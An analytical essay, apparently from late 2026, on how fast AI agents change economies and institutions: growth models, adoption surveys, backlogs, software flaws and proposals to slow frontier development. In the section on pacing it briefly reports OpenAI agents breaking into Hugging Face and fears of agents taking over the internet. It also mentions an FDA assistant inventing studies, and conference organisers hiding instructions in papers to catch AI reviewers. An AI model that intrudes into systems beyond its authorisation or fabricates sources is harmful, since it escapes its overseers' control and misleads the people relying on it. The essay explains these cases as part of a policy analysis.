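The two sides disagree even about present facts. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The figures probably differ so much because different kinds of doctors were asked different questions, and neither figure measures how often a chatbot's answer changed a patient's treatment.

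How much the boldest adopters of AI agents affect everyone else depends on what they can do without anyone's consent. A trading firm that automates its decisions forces its rivals to respond the same day, and an attacker using agents puts pressure on every company it can reach. But a drug company still needs patients for its trials and a regulator's approval, and a builder still needs planning permission. The argument that bold adopters set the pace for others is therefore most convincing for software, finance, computer security and war, and least convincing for medicine and construction.

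The group's main argument concerns adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. The group expected recursive self-improvement to begin in the laboratories two to ten years after mid-2025 and to make most other obstacles irrelevant. It would therefore expect heavy use by all three and visibly faster AI research by late 2026, but not necessarily much change at ordinary firms. Narayanan and Kapoor said the world of 2027 would look "pretty much like the world in 2025". They would expect better models, a great many users, few reorganised firms and hardly any effect on economic statistics.

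The two sides' expectations overlap so much that both can point to successes. The AI Futures Project's view fits both METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before and the US military's use of Claude to help rank targets. A clear acceleration in the wider economy would have been evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, and a laboratory that automated its research without pulling ahead would be evidence against the AI Futures Project's.

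Narayanan and Kapoor have since given self-improvement more weight. In 2025 they wrote that it wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove obstacles outside an AI system, but they conceded in a footnote that they would be more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happened. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gives self-improvement as his example of one. He still doubts that any single laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

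In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) used *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* to announce STABL, a non-profit that will study such questions. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and plan to test regularly whether agents can do open-ended AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers agents produced. The three researchers think the gap is widening between tasks a computer can score and messier ones. If they are right, most forecasts of self-improvement are based on the easier, computer-scored tasks.

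### Weak links

Many economists also expect slow change because most products need many different tasks, and plenty of one rarely makes up for a shortage of another. A parcel company that could do its accounts for free would still need drivers. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Jones writes that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

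If agents made tasks worth 30% of an economy's costs free, while the other 70% cost as much as before and had no substitute, each unit of output would cost 0.7 of what it did. The same money and workers could then produce 1/0.7 times as much, or 43% more. This is Amdahl's law applied to costs instead of time. Spread over ten years, the gain would add about 3.6% a year to other growth. To get it, though, businesses would have to move the freed workers or money into the remaining tasks. A delivery company, for example, would need its accountants to become drivers, or would need to hire more drivers with the savings. If it could do neither, it would deliver no extra parcels.

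The result changes greatly with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If *s* is the original cost share of the automated tasks and *p* is their new cost as a fraction of the old, output multiplies by

Y = [s × p^(1−σ) + (1 − s)]^(−1/(1−σ))

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes p^(−s). The table uses a share of 30%.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output if the tasks become ten times cheaper | Output if they become free | Share of spending on them when ten times cheaper |
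|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.37 times | 1.43 times | 4% |
| 0.5 | 1.58 times | 2.04 times | 12% |
| 1 | 2 times | no limit | 30% |
| 2 | 3.7 times | no limit | 81% |

Weak links persist when tasks can't easily replace one another. People then buy only a little more of whatever became cheap and spend most of the savings on what didn't. The expensive tasks come to make up nearly the whole economy, so further progress on the cheap ones adds little to growth. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is above 1, people instead spend a larger share of their money on the cheap tasks, and growth can accelerate sharply.

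When one industry becomes much more productive, spending shifts to industries that improve more slowly, which limits growth in the whole economy. Farming is the classic case. About 40% of American workers were farmers in 1900, and fewer than 2% are now, although they produce far more food. As food became cheaper, people spent the savings on housing, schooling and medicine, where productivity has grown more slowly. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so on the same reasoning an unlimited free supply of software would make the country only a few per cent richer.

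*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) measures how this has worked in the United States. At the level of individual tasks, the productivity of machines and other capital has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of people. Automation therefore raises growth mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk about the paper, attributes around half of past growth to automation. In slides from January, Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity below 1, which keeps their forecasts for AI modest.

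An economy with an elasticity of zero can still grow quickly if the automated share keeps rising. If agents take over 5% of the work people still do each year, and the cost of that work falls to almost nothing, output grows by about 5.3% a year from this alone. For output to grow by 13% a year, agents would have to take over 11.5% of the remaining work each year, and for 30% growth they would have to take over 23%. After ten years, people would still be doing 29% of the original work at 13% growth and 7% at 30% growth. Disagreements about growth are therefore largely about how fast agents take over new tasks.

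Jones agrees that growth would accelerate once machines handled the vast majority of the weak links. He adds that because one broken link makes a chain useless, someone who uses AI to attack a payment system or misuse a virology laboratory can do great damage long before AI has automated the rest of the economy.

The argument is weakest when it relies on a fixed list of irreplaceable tasks. A firm that waits a month for its lawyer may switch to a standard contract, and a shop that can't find a cashier may install self-service tills. Such changes take time, so substitution is probably easier over 20 years than over two. Weak links look like a strong reason to expect modest growth in the next few years, but they are a much less reliable guide to the 2040s.

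### How many firms use AI

The main official measure of AI use by US businesses is a survey the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking* (2026) cites an analysis by the office company WeWork that put the figure at 21.7% by July.

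EIG, a US research group, gives much lower figures for earlier dates: 4.6% at the start of 2024 and 10% in September 2025. At the time, the survey asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, which excluded uses such as a bakery writing its advertisements with ChatGPT. According to a Federal Reserve note (2026), the question has covered any business function since November 2025. Much of the jump between September and December therefore came from the new wording.

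Other surveys report far higher AI use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% of firms that used AI at the end of 2025 with the 41% of individuals who said they used generative AI for work. The Census counts a hairdresser and a supermarket chain as one firm each, and owners may not know whether their employees use chatbots.

The rise has not been steady either. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reports that in one survey, the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% to 37% between June and September 2025. In another, the share of working-age adults using it daily at work rose only from 12.1% to 12.6% over a year. The AI Futures Project had written that its own adoption figures were the lowest they would ever be, which may hold over several years but was wrong for some months on a similar measure. Growth resumed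 in 2026, when the Census figure rose by four percentage points between January and July.

These surveys count users, including people who open a chatbot once a week. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, a quarter of the share of hours, which amounts to assuming that people get 25% more done while using AI. At that rate, people would have to use AI for half of all working hours to raise national productivity by 12.5%.

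A survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia found a similar gap between use and effect. It ran between November 2025 and January 2026, before the newest agents. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) reports that 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% said it had not affected their productivity in the past three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment. The executives themselves used AI for about an hour and a half a week, and 28% never used it.

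Many small firms use AI without having reorganised their work around it. In August 2026 Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 business owners who had been through its training programme. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI, up from 56% two years earlier, but only 15% had fully built it into their main operations. Among the users, 84% had not changed the size of their workforce because of it. These owners are probably keener on AI than most, so full integration is probably rarer among small firms in general. Many of them seem to be at the same stage as factories in about 1900 that had installed electric motors but kept their old drive shafts.

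### Productivity and growth

Output per hour in US businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures are a poor guide, though. In the third quarter of 2025, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% but was only 1.9% higher than a year before, according to The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* (2026).

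Productivity growth over longer periods has not accelerated as agents have spread. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) gives revised growth figures of 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity grew by 2.1%, and output in the same businesses rose by 2.3%, an ordinary rate. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, but that improvement began before ChatGPT existed and includes the upheaval of the pandemic. AI may have contributed to it recently, but if agents had already added several percentage points a year to growth, the increase would be hard to miss.

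A smaller effect would be slow to show up in official statistics, because they average over the whole economy and the industries that have changed most are still a small part of it. The government also revises its figures. In November, it raised its estimate of productivity growth for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%.

Reorganisation can make productivity look worse at first. Suppose an insurer takes ten of its 100 employees off claims for a year to rebuild its forms and records around agents. It settles about 10% fewer claims with the same staff, and nobody records the new procedures as an investment. When the procedures start to raise output, measured productivity grows faster than actual productivity, because the earlier accounts left out the work of creating them. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, describes this pattern.

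Some benefits never appear in GDP. A woman who has an agent draft her will instead of paying a lawyer $500 gets the same document and keeps the money, but GDP no longer includes the lawyer's fee. The statistics also don't measure the pace of events. A wave of computer attacks can keep thousands of companies busy for weeks and leave output per hour almost unchanged. Flat productivity is therefore weak evidence that little is happening, though it is good evidence that agents haven't yet made the economy much richer.

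Forecasts range from barely noticeable to unprecedented.

| Forecast | Effect of AI |
|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu, economist | Productivity grows about 0.1% a year faster over the next decade |
| Executives of about 6,000 firms | Productivity rises 1.4% over three years, or about 0.5% a year |
| Figure from Jones and Tonetti's paper | Output is 4% higher by 2040, or about 0.3% a year |
| Fastest of Jones's main scenarios | The economy grows 13% a year by 2040 |
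| Blogger at Bayesian Investor | The economy grows at least 30% a year by 2040 |

In *High hopes*, Klement (2026) notes that the 0.3% productivity gain executives reported for the past three years matches Acemoglu's pessimism. American executives expected the largest gain, 2.3% over three years. Across all four countries, however, 60% of executives still expected no effect on productivity, and a few confident firms raised the average.

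Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, takes the 4% figure from Jones and Tonetti and attributes the gap mainly to weak links. By the arithmetic above, an economy would gain 4% if tasks worth less than 4% of its costs became free and nothing else changed. Anyone who believes agents will do most office work by 2040 will find that far too low. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to happen earlier, and so arrives at 30%.

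The fastest-growing large economies, such as China's in the decades after 1980, grew about 10% a year while adopting methods that already existed elsewhere. No large country has ever grown 30% a year. That is a reason to doubt such growth but not proof against it, because no country has ever been able to copy its workers, as it might with AI agents.

### Young workers

If agents are replacing people, beginners should be affected first, because they tend to do the routine work and a firm can stop hiring more easily than it can dismiss staff. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found no broad loss of jobs, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This figure is relative, so part of the gap could come from growth elsewhere.

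The Banque de France reported a milder version of this pattern in October, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, with no discernible fall in the total number employed. This is consistent with French firms, which face strict rules on dismissal, hiring less rather than dismissing staff. They may also have moved some young people to temporary contracts.

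Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to a November 2026 article by Head Topics. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that the labour market was weak in general. Similar weakness could explain part of the American and French results too. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back.

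The three findings are consistent with each other. Together they suggest that AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start in certain office jobs, without reducing employment overall. They can't establish how much of the difficulty is due to AI, because jobs exposed to AI differ from others in many ways, including how strongly interest rates affect them.

The executives in the four-country survey expected AI to cut employment by only 0.7% by 2028, or about 1.75 million jobs. American employees who answered the same question expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

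### Chips, power and trials

Agents also need hardware, which can't be copied the way software can. The most advanced AI chips depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes most of the chips. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began mass production there at the end of 2024. Memory chips are scarce as well. In October 2025, the Korean manufacturer SK Hynix said it had already sold its entire 2026 output of them.

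Electricity is a tighter constraint in some places than in others. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and would roughly double their consumption by 2030. The world can supply that much, but data centres cluster in a few regions, where their operators want power sooner than utilities can expand supply. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in *Queued Up* (2024) that US power plants completed in 2023 typically started operating nearly five years after their developers requested a grid connection, compared with less than two years for those completed in 2008.

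Limited electricity supply is already raising prices. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. The price it pays rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year that began in June 2024 to $329.17 for the year that began in June 2026, largely because of expected demand from data centres. Households pay part of this cost through their bills, which gives people who have never used an agent a reason to oppose new data centres.

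Companies willing to take risks can avoid some of the delay. Elon Musk's xAI built the first stage of its Memphis data centre in 122 days in 2024 by using an empty factory and bringing in gas turbines before the grid could supply enough power. Few sites have such a building, and turbine makers now have backlogs of several years, so this shortcut gets harder as more companies try it.

Slow adoption could also limit data-centre construction. Mint cites a forecast that big technology companies will spend $5 trillion on AI infrastructure by 2030. To justify that spending, they would need about $650 billion a year in AI revenue, compared with roughly $50 billion in late 2025, and most of that revenue has to come from ordinary businesses. If those businesses take decades to reorganise, investors may stop paying for data centres long before chips or power run out.

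Clinical trials are the physical limit that depends most on what people decide. A new drug typically spends about ten years in trials and approval, but the Covid-19 vaccines took less than one. Moderna settled on its vaccine design by 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The other eleven months went mostly on testing and production. Companies ran trial stages in parallel, governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether they would work, and regulators reviewed results as they arrived. The companies still had to give the vaccine to tens of thousands of people and wait for enough participants to fall ill.

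Kapoor and colleagues want researchers who find such a bottleneck to ask which parts of drug testing could be done faster or by computer simulation. For most drugs, much of the ten years is spent raising money, recruiting patients and waiting between stages, and people could shorten all of these steps.

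## What happens when institutions are slower than events

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. They open *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* by imagining the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. In their scenario, the Second World War takes about seven months and ends with the atomic bomb. Thirty former colonies become independent states and write constitutions within a year. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, those involved would probably have taken a much riskier course.

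If everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen faster. But new technology doesn't make people think, learn or persuade each other any faster, and elections and parliamentary sessions still happen on their usual dates. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version of their thought experiment, in which technology changes as much as it did between 1925 and 2025, but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. They expect AI advisers to help, perhaps a great deal, but not to remove these limits. They don't claim that fast progress is worse than slow progress overall.

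### Why hard-to-reverse decisions bunch together

Some decisions are very hard to undo. Once two rival countries have built a new weapon, for example, neither can easily give it up while the other keeps it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to lead to many such decisions, including who may claim resources in space and whether digital beings have rights.

A rule from queueing theory called Little's law gives the average number of decisions in progress at once:

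N = r × W

where *r* is the number of new decisions each year and *W* is the number of years it takes to settle one. Suppose a century of technology raises 20 hard-to-reverse decisions, and each takes three years of negotiation. Spread over a hundred years, that is one every five years, and on average 0.6 are open at any time. Squeezed into ten years, there are two a year and six open at once. The same presidents, diplomats and committees have to deal with all six, so each one may take longer than three years, which pushes *N* up further.

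When events bunch together, governments also have less time to learn from mistakes. They had 23 years between the bombing of Hiroshima and the signing of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, during which they tried test bans, inspections and a hotline. At ten times the speed, they would have had about 28 months. If a decision takes two years to show results, governments in the compressed decade will have faced four more decisions before they see its results.

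This reasoning assumes that institutions must make decisions about an invention as soon as it exists. If firms adopt inventions slowly, those decisions would be spread over a longer period. A slow institution also creates a queue only for things that need its consent, such as new drugs. When events don't need consent, as with attacks on software, a slow response leaves people exposed.

Amodei makes a similar distinction in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026. He worries that regulators will delay the benefits of new drugs, because a flood of candidates could overwhelm an approval system designed on the assumption that most of them won't work. But he worries that rules for AI itself will arrive too late.

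### How a backlog grows

Imagine an office that receives 100 cases a week and can decide 110. In the simplest queueing model, where cases arrive at random and some take longer than others, the average time from filing to decision, in weeks, is

W = 1 / (c − a)

where *c* is the number of cases the office can decide in a week and *a* is the number that arrive. With 100 filings, a case takes a tenth of a week, or half a working day. With 109, it takes a full week. A 9% rise in filings makes the office ten times slower, even though it can still keep up.

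If agents raise filings to 150 a week, the backlog grows by 40 cases a week. After a year it reaches 2,080 cases, and a new case waits about 19 weeks. People who filed without an agent wait just as long. The table shows what happens in the second year if the office hires more staff.

| Decisions a week in the second year | Backlog at the end of it | Wait for a new case |
|---|---|---|
| 110 (no new staff) | 4,160 | 38 weeks |
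| 150 | 2,080 | 14 weeks |
| 190 | almost none | less than a day |

If the office only matches the new rate of filings, the backlog stops growing but doesn't shrink. To clear it within a year, the office has to decide 73% more cases than it could at the start. An office that can't hire may limit filings, require more effort to file, or handle the most important cases first. It may also spend less time on each case, which will be the hardest of these changes for outsiders to notice.

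### Papers, grants and objections

STOC, one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in 2025 and about 800 again in 2026. Its public list for 2027 shows 1,665. The programme committee has 99 members and about 13 weeks, from 2 November to 1 February, to choose among them. If three committee members read each paper, each member would have about 50 papers to read, compared with about 24 if there were 800 submissions.

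The organisers had expected this, and wrote that AI had made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. Under the STOC rules for 2027, nobody may be an author on more than five submissions, every submission is public and carries its authors' names, and an author has to record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. The video restores some of the effort that AI removed, and it adds little work for the committee, whose members can skip it unless they have doubts.

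A limit of five papers per author affects only the most prolific authors, though, and doesn't stop twice as many people from sending one paper each. The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, and perhaps many more without new rules. Nobody can know how many the rules deterred. Submissions have grown faster at ICLR, a machine learning conference, rising from 12,000 to 20,000 and then 60,000 in two years.

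More papers needn't mean worse papers, since AI has also helped solve famous problems in this field. But at the management journal *Organization Science*, the extra work seems to have been weaker. Submissions rose 42% after ChatGPT appeared, according to Cohen's *AI is flooding peer review*, and the editors found that papers with more AI-written text were harder to read and more likely to fail review. They used a program to estimate how much of each text AI wrote. The result may also partly reflect which authors use AI most.

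Public bodies have met the same problem. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, which funds much of the country's medical research, set an annual limit of six grant applications per scientist after one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The Guardian described a British service called Objector that charges £45 and uses AI to find grounds for opposing a neighbour's building plans. Planning officers have to consider every relevant objection, however little work went into it. Judges now also have to check whether the precedents cited in a filing exist. By late 2025 the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had listed more than 500 court decisions worldwide that dealt with material AI had made up.

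Many of the extra filings are legitimate. Someone who couldn't afford a lawyer may use an agent to claim a benefit the law has always allowed. The backlog used to be shorter partly because such people gave up. A fee or a demanding form would shorten it by discouraging them again.

### Software flaws

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a database of publicly reported software flaws. Its analysts add details such as how severe each flaw is and which products have it. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) reports that they processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. They still fell behind because people reported 48,171.

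In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to process every reported software flaw. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers already use and those in federal or critical software. It also dropped routine work on unprocessed reports from before March (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). At the time, an engineer at Cisco was forecasting about 70,000 new flaws for the year. The count had passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026). If NIST had kept processing about 800 a week, as it did in 2025, its backlog would have grown by nearly 1,400 a week.

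Processing only some flaws does little harm if analysts pick the ones attackers will exploit, but they have to guess which those are. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that the security firm VulnCheck says has barely changed, according to the French technology site Clubic.

Somebody has to repair a software flaw after it is found. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source developers early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws before attackers did. Anthropic also scans open-source software and keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has reported. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describe the situation as of 2 November.

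| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| All findings in open-source software | 37,966 |
| Entered in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Of those, duplicates or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| Confirmed but not yet reported | 193 |
| Reported but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September, and the ledger recorded only 15 new fixes. But about four fifths of the findings hadn't reached the ledger. Anthropic said in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", so the largest backlog was inside the company.

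The maintainers of open-source programs, who are often volunteers, also have a backlog. By May, some had asked Anthropic to slow its reports down, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. False alarms add to their work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, analysed 34 of the 45 reports he had received and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. Anthropic has since sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything, which moves some of the checking from its staff to them.

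VulnCheck's picture is too bleak in one respect. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of the figures, points out that the ledger covers only open-source software and so omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Mozilla, which has paid engineers, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Whether flaws get fixed seems to depend heavily on having staff to fix them.

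### The cryptography findings

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The companies had told the US government first. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

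Both companies brought their own switch to those standards forward to the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" theirs, The Record reported.

Replacing cryptography usually takes many years. Researchers showed in 2005 that SHA-1, a method for detecting changes to files and certificates, was weaker than its designers intended. Web browsers accepted certificates based on it until about 2017, and NIST plans to retire it completely only at the end of 2030. NIST asked for proposals for post-quantum standards in 2016, published the first finished ones in August 2024 and then proposed to give organisations until 2035 to switch.

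That slow work was a great advantage in December. Cryptographers had spent eight years publicly attacking the candidates for the new standard because they feared quantum computers, so the standard was ready when a different threat appeared. If the same weaknesses had been found in 2020, organisations would have had no finished standard to adopt. A company that controls its own servers can now adopt the standard within months, but a bank also has to replace card readers and cash machines. It is too early to tell how many organisations will follow the two laboratories' timetable.

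The government apparently tried to slow the discoveries too. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* cites a New York Times report that the agency asked for the pause and wanted any further work left to a small team coordinating with it. In their statement, the companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

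### Institutions with agents of their own

An office flooded by agents can use agents too. Suppose the staff in the earlier example spend half their time reading and sorting cases, and agents cut that time to a tenth. Each case then takes 55% of the staff time it used to, so the office can decide 200 a week instead of 110. It could handle the 150 new filings each week and clear the backlog in about 42 weeks.

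Some public bodies have tried using AI to work faster. In 2025 the British government tested a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and reported that it sorted them into nearly the same themes as officials did. The US Food and Drug Administration introduced an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025, after a reviewer in the pilot said it cut tasks from three days to minutes. CNN reported the next month that some staff had caught Elsa inventing studies, so they spent part of the saved time checking its output. In August 2026 NIST asked the public how to modernise its vulnerability database for research with AI (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

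Academic conferences disagree about how much AI to allow in reviewing papers. In 2026 STOC let authors ask for an AI check of their mathematics before submission and kept the results from the committee. For 2027, its reviewers may use AI themselves. The International Conference on Machine Learning, by contrast, banned some reviewers from using it. Its organisers hid instructions in the papers that made AI tools write telltale phrases. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that the organisers caught about 2% of authors, who also served as reviewers, and rejected their papers.

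Agents can speed up sorting, translating, summarising, looking up precedents and drafting letters. Other steps are slow because they are meant to give people time to respond. When a US agency makes a new rule, it normally has to ask for public comments, often for 60 days, and then wait at least 30 days after publishing the final rule before it takes effect. An agent could summarise the comments overnight, but a fishing cooperative still needs time to hear about the rule, discuss it and agree on an answer. If agents wrote and read all the comments, the agency could finish in an afternoon without learning whether the people affected would accept the result.

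Appeals have a similar limit. An appeal protects people only if somebody looks at the case afresh, and a model that handles both the decision and the appeal may well repeat its mistake. European data protection law generally lets people refuse decisions with legal effects made by a machine alone and ask for a human to step in, but each person who asks must then wait for someone to be available.

From 2015, in a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government automated its calculation of welfare debts without making appeals easier. It spread people's yearly income evenly over the year, which produced false debts for people with irregular work. The scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week, whereas staff had previously handled about 20,000 cases a year, and recipients had to prove that the debts were wrong. The government later agreed to repay about A$721 million on 470,000 debts. Robodebt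 used simple arithmetic, not AI, and a good AI agent might have noticed the irregular incomes, but any error in a system that fast reaches many people before the first appeal is over.

### Attempts to set the pace

If institutions can't speed up enough, slowing AI development is the obvious alternative. Over six months of 2026, people inside the leading companies moved towards that view.

In his June essay, Amodei compared politics to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He wanted the United States to treat the most powerful models like aircraft, with mandatory outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block a model that failed, but he didn't ask for a slowdown.

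In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they included Amodei, Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist) and Shengjia Zhao (Meta's chief scientist). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means for a slowdown, but didn't call for an immediate one. Their reason was that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

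Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that the signatories wanted government help because of a prisoner's dilemma. Every laboratory might prefer that all of them slow down, but each has a reason to keep going whatever the others do. A laboratory that slows alone falls behind, and one that keeps its speed while the others slow down can take the lead.

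By September Amodei had gone further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His first reason is that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which METR's later estimate of a doubling at Anthropic also suggests. His second is that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He thinks earlier calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of 2023. He believes that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

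Anthropic CEO Amodei proposes three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

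The second step faced a legal challenge. In early September, lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown already amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported.

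US antitrust law has long forbidden rivals to agree to limit what they sell, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. Public statements are much weaker evidence of an agreement than a written ban, so the subscribers may well lose. The threat of such lawsuits could still discourage companies from working out details together. Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman said safety work needn't wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

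A law could set the same limits for everyone without rivals having to agree. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which has passed. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
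| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended harm to others, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Only the SAFE AI Act would directly limit the pace of development, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Anthropic kept improving its models at the rate METR estimated, it would make as much progress in those 18 months as it used to make in about three years.

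Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, sets out principles for a stricter law, including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new frontier model to improve the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait of its own and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Anthropic used some of the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

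### Objections to slowing down

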